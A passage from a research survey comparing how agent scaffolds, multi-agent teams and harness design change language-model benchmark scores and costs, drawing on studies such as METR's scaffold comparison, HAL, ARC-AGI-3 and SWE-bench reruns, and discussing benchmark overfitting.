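| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither one agent nor a team can reason usefully. At 1,000, one agent leads every team by at least three points. By 10,000, three of the five teams have nearly caught up, so the result is closer to "teams don't help" than to "teams do worse". One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored higher with debate (45.8%) than alone (42.8%) on the harder set of questions at the largest budget.

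The budgets were upper limits, so the models could use less. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the pipeline as alone, but the pipeline scored lower. The single agent was right and the pipeline wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer.

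Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect such losses. Let Y be the correct answer, C a single agent's full context, and M the messages that a team derives from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result, gives I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. An ideal single agent could always do at least as well as the team, because it could write the same messages itself and then follow the team's procedure.

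Real models often overlook things in a long or messy context. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the pipeline, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what an agent meets in practice.

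The argument also holds only if the messages contain just the information the single agent already has. A worker that searches the web adds new information, but Tran and Kiela left tools out of their experiments. Their result therefore applies to reasoning over a given question, and much less to research that takes hours.

### Teams that build whole applications

Newer models come with built-in support for subagents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two of these models on building 50 web applications from written specifications. The lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. An application's score is the share of its tests that passed, and "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

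| Model and effort | One agent, % | Cost per application, $ | Team, % | Cost per application, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 1.22 | 84.9 | 3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 4.82 | 90.4 | 8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 4.08 | 91.2 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 23.77 | 93.2 | 122 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort is statistically significant, and even that gain mostly disappears at equal cost. With $3.07 per application, one agent could instead build 51% of the applications at maximum effort and the rest at medium effort. That mixture would score about 83.5%, which is 1.4 points below the team, a difference well within the uncertainty. Similarly, in Starace's GAIA results, using a planner, actor and rater made GPT-5.5 more expensive but not more accurate.

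Much of the extra cost came from repeated reading. Each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, which the scaffold resends to the model at every call. At maximum effort, the Opus subagents together read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

Teams can save time even when they don't improve the result. GPT 6 Sol's team took 28 minutes at maximum effort, compared with 38 for the single agent. Opus's teams were slower than its single agents because the lead agent usually ran builders and testers one after another. Vals AI ran each set-up only once, and all the tasks were web applications.

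### The largest teams

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

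A typical agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to Anthropic figures cited in daniel-guooo's *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*. The multi-agent team therefore probably used close to four times as many tokens as the single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

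Teams can still help under that explanation, because a single agent's context fills up and it may have no good way to use four times as many tokens. But Anthropic's headline comparison doesn't include a single-agent system with the same token budget, such as one that runs several independent searches and merges the results in a final call. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 90.2% gain came from the orchestrator.

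In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic compared agents working independently with a group of 45 agents that shared a forum, looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to a Chinese-language summary by 冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. In the parts of the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but about half of its flaws were in parts that the independent agents had no instructions to search.

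The coordinated agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The coordinated agents chose where to look and developed specialities, while the independent agents worked through assigned areas. A safety evaluator running only the independent agents would have missed most of the flaws found overall, partly because those agents used fewer tokens and had less code to search.

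The largest team efforts have been in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. They coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on each other and which still need a proof. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of the project and duplicated work.

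Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and a newer model, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One lead agent directed 999 helpers, which shared a general-purpose database and a code repository instead of Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first team. But Anthropic also gave them 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (minor results used in a larger proof) that the first team had already proved, so neither the simpler scaffold nor the newer model explains all of the savings.

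The second proof took about 2 billion output tokens. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a single agent would need more than seven months to write that much. The proofs show that large teams can stay organised enough to finish a huge project, and that running agents in parallel saves a lot of time. Anthropic reports no single-agent run at the same cost, so the proofs don't show whether a team produces more mathematics per token.

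Other large projects have the same gap. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Carlini did not compare the result with that of one agent working through the same number of sessions.

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, compare ways of organising the same model. On 23 very hard maths problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% with independent agents, 57% with a team of four, and 78% with a phased design that explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer. The increase from 8 problems to 18 is hard to attribute to chance, but the results don't include costs, so extra spending could explain part of it. The researchers attribute the increase to escaping "idea basins",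 in which agents get stuck on one line of reasoning. Cai and colleagues saw the same pattern in the research agents that fork-and-flush was meant to help.

### Which tasks suit a team

Whether several agents beat one depends mostly on whether the work can be divided. Company filings, code directories and lemmas can all go to separate agents that don't have to wait long for one another. In PlanCraft each step depends on the one before, so splitting the task only adds messages. Programming falls in between. According to Anthropic's 2025 post, as translated by Chiao, most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

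A team of agents is also more useful when the material is too large for one context, or when side tasks would fill the main agent's context with irrelevant detail. Anthropic is cautious even in these cases. Its January 2026 guide says that some engineering teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well, according to panicdev (2026) in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*. The guide also says that multi-agent systems usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, as Coleman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*.

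Reliable checks on each part of the work probably help too. In the Fermat project, the proof checker rejected any invalid lemma before another agent could build on it. The forecasting pipeline had no such check, so weak evidence at the first stage led to a confident final answer. No experiment here varies only the quality of the checks, so this is an inference from very different projects.

Whether the agents work for the same people also matters. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

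Kim and colleagues estimate from a regression on their 260 combinations that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%.

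The evidence for the threshold is weaker than it first appears. The 0.040 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the −0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after that adjustment is a different one, and it shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. A low single-agent score is also not enough to justify using a team. On the three benchmarks where single agents scored below 45%, the orchestrator greatly improved the score for financial analysis, made no difference for web research, and lowered the score for command-line work.

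## How far the choice of scaffold moves one model's score

The experiments on retries and on teams mostly change one part of a scaffold, but users and evaluators usually choose between whole scaffolds, such as Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop. That choice can change a single model's score by anywhere from no measurable amount to more than 35 percentage points. On coding tasks, well-built scaffolds tend to score about the same. Several of the largest gaps involve a scaffold that cuts off or discards something the model needs, though in two of the best-known cases nobody has established the cause.

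### Product scaffolds against plain loops

METR has not optimised its two main scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for any one family of models. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering into their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and have tuned them to their own models. If that work helps models with long tasks, METR's published time horizons are too low. In February 2026, METR reported a test of this that compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its existing measurements of the model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its existing measurements of that model in Triframe.

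METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew random samples from the real results, with repeats allowed, recalculated both time horizons, and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%. The GPT-5 comparison between Codex and Triframe leans towards Triframe, which is the more elaborate of the two, since Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor.

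The statistic measures confidence about which scaffold is ahead, not the size of the gap. Two very uncertain time-horizon estimates could also produce a share near 50%, so the result doesn't prove that Claude Code and ReAct perform equally well.

A scaffold that uses more tokens could score lower simply because it runs out of them. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million. To check whether these budgets were enough, it recalculated each agent's score at lower token limits, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

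The comparison has other limits. METR had to adapt both products to its testing system, and it thinks extra prompting against giving up early might improve them moderately. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. METR doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter for a safety evaluation. Both products are also designed for a person who checks in on the work, and these runs had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more. On a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers.

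METR's less formal tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements from the product scaffolds either.

### Small differences in score, larger ones in cost

Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks in a 2026 study presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Each attempt had a 15-minute limit. The scaffolds shared nearly the same system prompt but kept their own tools and context management.

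| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, % solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, % solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

The largest difference in score, 8 points with MiniMax, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. The scaffolds failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

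The 40-fold difference in tokens is harder to believe. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, so 28,142 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt. An attempt averaged 18 turns, so each turn used about 750 tokens. But a scaffold normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every call. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions in three other scaffolds. The smallest set, from a bare loop with a single tool, took up about 800 tokens, not counting the history.

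Goose's figure therefore probably omits much of the model's input. Vats and Golev used each scaffold's own total without converting the totals to a common measure, and they mention accounting differences as one possible reason for the gap. The other two scaffolds differ in tokens per solved task by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop that gives the model only a command line. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each combination solved in each run.

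| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

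No scaffold leads consistently. Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds' scores are within 1.5 points of each other. Changing the scaffold changed whether the model passed or failed on a median of 13% of tasks. Running the same scaffold again also changed 13% of outcomes, while changing the model changed 26%.

Four of the models also attempted most of the benchmark's remaining tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Across those four, Claude Code scored an average of 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence against a general advantage for the more elaborate scaffold on this kind of work.

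A single run can easily mislead, even with 445 tasks. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some pairings of model and scaffold differed by more. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. A length limit on each model reply seems to be partly responsible. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. 34 OpenCode attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit and repeated 73 of the affected tasks twice. OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

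OpenCode also had the largest lead, scoring 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That may be partly luck, because it is the largest gap in 21 comparisons and the same pair differed by less than two points on the larger set.

Costs varied more than scores did, though how much depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, about 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent, but a lighter scaffold isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the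 history.

### HAL and the CORE-Bench surprise

Much larger differences appeared on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team led from Princeton built to compare models under equal conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can run any scaffold on any of nine benchmarks, spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and record every model call and its cost. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models, for about $40,000 in total.

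Most benchmarks on HAL have a scaffold written specifically for them. For example, CORE-Agent has prompts for reproducing the results of scientific papers, and SWE-Agent has its own commands for editing code. To find out whether this specialisation is worth the effort, Kapoor and colleagues also built one general scaffold and ran it unchanged on three benchmarks. They discarded the specialised scaffold for one of the three because its worked examples included real test questions, which left two comparisons.

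The specialised scaffold scored higher than the general one in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 runs. The 12 runs on each benchmark include some models twice, at different reasoning settings, so they are not fully independent. The SWE-bench result is more convincing than the CORE-Bench result, which could easily be chance.

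The ranking of two scaffolds built for the web depended on the model in tests on Online Mind2Web, a browsing benchmark. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, a browser automation framework, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

The HAL team designed HAL on the assumption that a scaffold would work about equally well for different models. That assumption failed in late 2025 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. The team had just reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent when Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better with Claude Code, as they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table combines the scores in that post with costs from HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench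 Hard*.

| Model | CORE-Agent, % | Cost of all tasks, $ | Claude Code, % | Cost of all tasks, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 100 | 47 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 412 | 42 | 332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 92 | 62 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 169 | 78 | 87 |

Opus 4.5 solved 35 of 45 tasks with Claude Code and 19 with CORE-Agent, a gap far too large to be due to chance, and the Claude Code run cost about half as much. Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, but only by four tasks, and each figure comes from a single run, so this is weak evidence that CORE-Agent was the better scaffold for that model. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why switching to Claude Code affected the two models so differently.

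Carlini had also found grading errors. The grader accepted only one answer on some tasks whose instructions allowed several, and it rejected some correct numbers over tiny rounding differences. The HAL team corrected the grading of eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online. This raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's contribution is the 36-point difference between the uncorrected scores, 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code.

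The HAL team was unsure of the cause. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

Claude Code is a general scaffold with nothing written for CORE-Bench, so this result also limits what can be concluded from HAL's earlier comparison of specialised and general scaffolds. With Opus 4.5, HAL's own general scaffold scored 33%, nine points below CORE-Agent, while Claude Code scored 36 points above CORE-Agent. Specialised scaffolds may have beaten HAL's general scaffold because it was weak.

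### Starace's registered predictions

Starace wrote down predictions and an analysis plan for the GAIA study before collecting data. The plan was for five models to each attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. The study completed 5,907 of these 6,255 attempts.

The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 depends on how the analysis counts attempts that crashed because of a software defect. The crashes happened when Anthropic's software library could not read a certain error code from Anthropic's page-fetching tool, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. Starace therefore calculated the results twice, once counting the crashed attempts as wrong and once leaving them out. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

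| Model | Crashes counted as wrong, points | Crashes left out, points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The 14-point figure for Opus would be right if every crashed attempt would have failed anyway. The 28-point figure would be right if those attempts would have done as well as the rest. They might have done worse, because the crashes followed trouble fetching a page, and questions whose sources are hard to reach are probably harder than average.

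ReAct's tools differed from those of the other scaffolds, which adds to the uncertainty. On the harder questions, the planner, actor and rater clearly beat ReAct with Claude Haiku and Opus, by 11 and 14 points even with crashes counted as wrong, but they had no clear advantage with Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace attributes this pattern to model families, though it could come from differences between the search tools instead. The structured scaffolds used each company's own search tool where one was available, while ReAct used the same browser for every model.

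Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on, but turned it off because the cost was unpredictable in pilot runs. With reasoning on, a model can plan before it acts even in a plain loop, so a separate planning step might have helped less. The results apply most directly to models that answer without extended reasoning.

The two structured scaffolds have the same tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their scores. Gemini did best with the planner followed by an executor, scoring 86% on the harder questions, compared with 75% with the team. On the easier questions, the same scaffold was clearly the worst for Haiku, which scored 23% with it, 23 points below its best. So a scaffold's structure can change a model's score a lot even when the tools are the same, but a structure that helps one model can badly hurt another.

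Some of Starace's registered predictions failed. Starace expected a plan made in advance to help most on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty supported this, and that effect disappeared when crashed attempts were excluded. Starace also expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold. With crashes excluded, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds in the study.

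### A scaffold that discards the model's reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how few actions this takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports each model's results in two scaffolds. The standard one is the same for every company's models and passes on only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

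The table shows the scores and total costs at six reasoning-effort settings, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider adapter, % | Standard, cost in $ thousand | Provider adapter, cost in $ thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
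| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

At maximum effort, the adapter adds 36 points and cuts the cost by a third. At low effort, it adds 80 points. Reasoning effort matters a lot in the standard scaffold but hardly at all with the adapter. This suggests that the model spends much of its effort in the standard scaffold re-deriving what it had already understood. On games the model solved both with and without the adapter, it used about half as many tokens with it.

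The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), it got that score with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a smaller gap. ARC Prize lists it at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives its standard score as 79%. If the 97.7% did come from an adapter, GPT-6.2 leads Fable with adapters but trails it with the standard scaffold.

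ARC Prize began to publish both kinds of score after a dispute over an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran the model in its own set-up and claimed a win over Claude Opus 5. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one standard approach without company-specific settings.

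Both positions are reasonable because the two scaffolds measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare when each must track the game in its own visible notes. The adapter shows what a customer could get from the model, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know. An evaluator who used only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

The adapter simply keeps information that the standard scaffold discards, so it is not an elaborate scaffold in the sense of using planning, reflection or multiple agents. Outsiders can't build this feature on their own because OpenAI hides the reasoning from them, and they depend on its interface to carry that reasoning forward.

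### Five scaffolds or five runs

Different scaffolds might also bring out different abilities in the same model, so any single scaffold would show only part of what the model can do. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *ReCreate*, based on results from five leading open-source scaffolds running GPT-4o on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. At least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model was capable of solving the 37 issues the best scaffold missed but another solved, and that the best scaffold's design held it back.

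Five runs of any one scaffold would also solve more issues together than a single run does, and the analysis doesn't control for this. A rough calculation shows that this effect could explain the whole gain from pooling five scaffolds. Suppose the best scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each of 78 of the 300 issues, or 26%, and that the rest always turn out the same way. Two runs would then disagree on 13% of the issues, which is the rate Liu and Han measured for reruns on hard tasks. One run would solve half of the 78, or 39, on average. Five runs would solve 78 × (1 − 1/2⁵), or about 76, at least once. The difference is 37 issues, the same as the gain from pooling.

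The exact match is a coincidence. On easier tasks, Liu and Han's reruns disagreed on only about 7% of outcomes, and at that rate five runs would gain about 20 issues. GPT-4o is older than any model they tested and may be either more or less consistent than those models. Still, repeated runs could plausibly account for between half and all of the 37 issues.

Chance is a weaker explanation for why only 52 issues were solved by all five scaffolds. The four weaker scaffolds solved between 102 and 119 issues each. If a scaffold that solves 110 had the same 78 coin-flip issues, it would solve about 73 issues in all of five runs. The lower figure of 52 suggests that the scaffolds differ somewhat in which issues they can solve.

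Liu and Han tested whether each scaffold has its own set of tasks that it reliably solves, and found no evidence that it does. They looked at cases where two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both of two separate rounds of runs. The same scaffold did better both times in only 5 of these 12 cases. When they compared two models instead of two scaffolds, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases. These numbers are small and come from only two models.

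Reaching a pooled score in practice also requires someone who can tell which of the five answers is right. The agent cannot see the tests that grade SWE-bench, so a user with five proposed fixes would still have to choose one.

The rest of the ReCreate paper presents a system that writes scaffolds automatically, starting from a minimal one for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 4.5 reads records of GPT-5 mini's attempts at about 20 practice tasks, works out why they succeeded or failed, and edits the prompts, tools and memory. In data-analysis tasks, for example, the agent often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on the data used to fit it, and the obvious remedy was a rule to set some data aside for testing.

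On tasks outside the practice set, the resulting scaffolds averaged 66.2% across 13 groups of tasks, compared with 60.6% for the best competing method. The lead was one to two points on software issues, well within chance, and larger on some data-analysis problems. The comparison has no retry baseline. When GPT-5 mini did the editing itself, the scaffolds did worse than human-designed ones in most areas. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from a stronger model writing its advice into a weaker model's scaffold.

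### Whether fit explains the differences

One way to reconcile these results is that the fit between model, tools and scaffold matters more than how elaborate the scaffold is. A scaffold fits badly if it cuts off the model's replies, discards its reasoning, or gives instructions that conflict with the task.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence for this view, and OpenCode's trouble with long replies from Qwen3.8-27B is a smaller example. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case from another comparison, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold, while models without that training varied far less.

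HAL's records contain many smaller mismatches. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. On one of these benchmarks, the task instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong.

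METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that fit matters between well-built scaffolds, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

But a company's own scaffold often doesn't get the best results from its models, which suggests that fit is not decisive. Claude Code did not beat ReAct in METR's test of Opus 4.5. With Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found it level with the other two scaffolds on hard tasks and at most about two points ahead on the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, which is within the range of its results in the other three.

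On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on METR's tasks it did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. The tasks were different, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the gap on CORE-Bench was due more to CORE-Agent lowering the model's score than to Claude Code raising it. If so, a plain loop like ReAct might also have closed most of that gap.

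A scaffold's design can also matter when there is no obvious mismatch to fix. HAL's specialised scaffold for software issues beat its general one in 11 of 12 runs, with models from several companies. Fork-and-flush, which adds scheduled restarts to an ordinary coding agent that already worked, beat independent attempts at equal cost.

Fit is also easier to identify after an experiment than before one. Any large gap between two scaffolds can be called a mismatch afterward, but some of Starace's registered predictions failed, which shows how hard it is to predict which pairing will do well. Starace suggests that evaluators run at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. An evaluator who does this and keeps the highest score should also rerun the scaffold that produced it, because the best of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

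## Whether leaderboard gains carry over to new tasks

An evaluator who keeps the best of several scaffolds partly selects for luck. Builders who revise one scaffold against the same benchmark for months select for luck much more strongly, and they can also write what they learn about the tasks into the program. Their gains may disappear on new tasks, with a different model, or in real work. A scaffold can help every model on only one benchmark, or only one model on many tasks. Few direct tests exist, and in the clearest one a general-purpose scaffold kept its high scores on new tasks. There is less evidence on scaffolds tuned to one benchmark, and it is less favourable.

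### How a scaffold overfits

A model overfits a benchmark when its training data includes the tasks or their answers. A scaffold can overfit even if the tasks were never in the model's training data, because its builders run it on the benchmark, read the failures, and change a prompt or add a rule. Some of these changes, such as an instruction to run the tests before submitting, would also help on other tasks, but some help only on the tasks that prompted them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a program with a stored list of answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks, which typically have only a few hundred tasks.

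Even a scaffold with no task-specific rules can also look better than it is if its builders test many versions and report the best one. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the team publishes that version, it will report a gain of about nine points, but the score will fall back to about 50% on new tasks. Held-out tasks, which the builders do not see while they work, reveal both this problem and the use of task-specific rules.

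### STeP on WebArena

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, the agent at the top of the WebArena leaderboard in 2024. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. One task is to post a question in a forum about New York. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the best baseline score in the paper that introduced WebArena and over ten percentage points more than the next-best agent.

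Part of STeP's advantage came from steps its developers wrote in advance for WebArena's tasks. For example, several Reddit tasks involve opening a user's profile, and STeP has a fixed rule for this that adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. The rule would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses, and WebArena does not test for such changes.

As with AutoGPT's steps, small failure rates compound, because an agent may use such rules dozens of times in one task. If each use has a 99% chance of working and failures are independent, a task with 50 uses succeeds only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). But failures may not be independent. A changed profile address, for example, would break every task that involves a profile without affecting the others.

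STeP's developers designed its policies to be combined to carry out fixed tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design makes sense for that purpose. A company that automates the same ten tasks on its own website, for example, might want such rules. But STeP's score of 35.8% is a misleading guide to how well it would browse the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to score drastically lower on unfamiliar websites, where none of the rules would apply, though they did not test this.

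The developers' defence also matters for the debate about risk, because an attacker with one fixed target doesn't need a scaffold that works anywhere else. An overfitted scaffold could still be dangerous if the target closely resembles the tasks its builders tuned it on.

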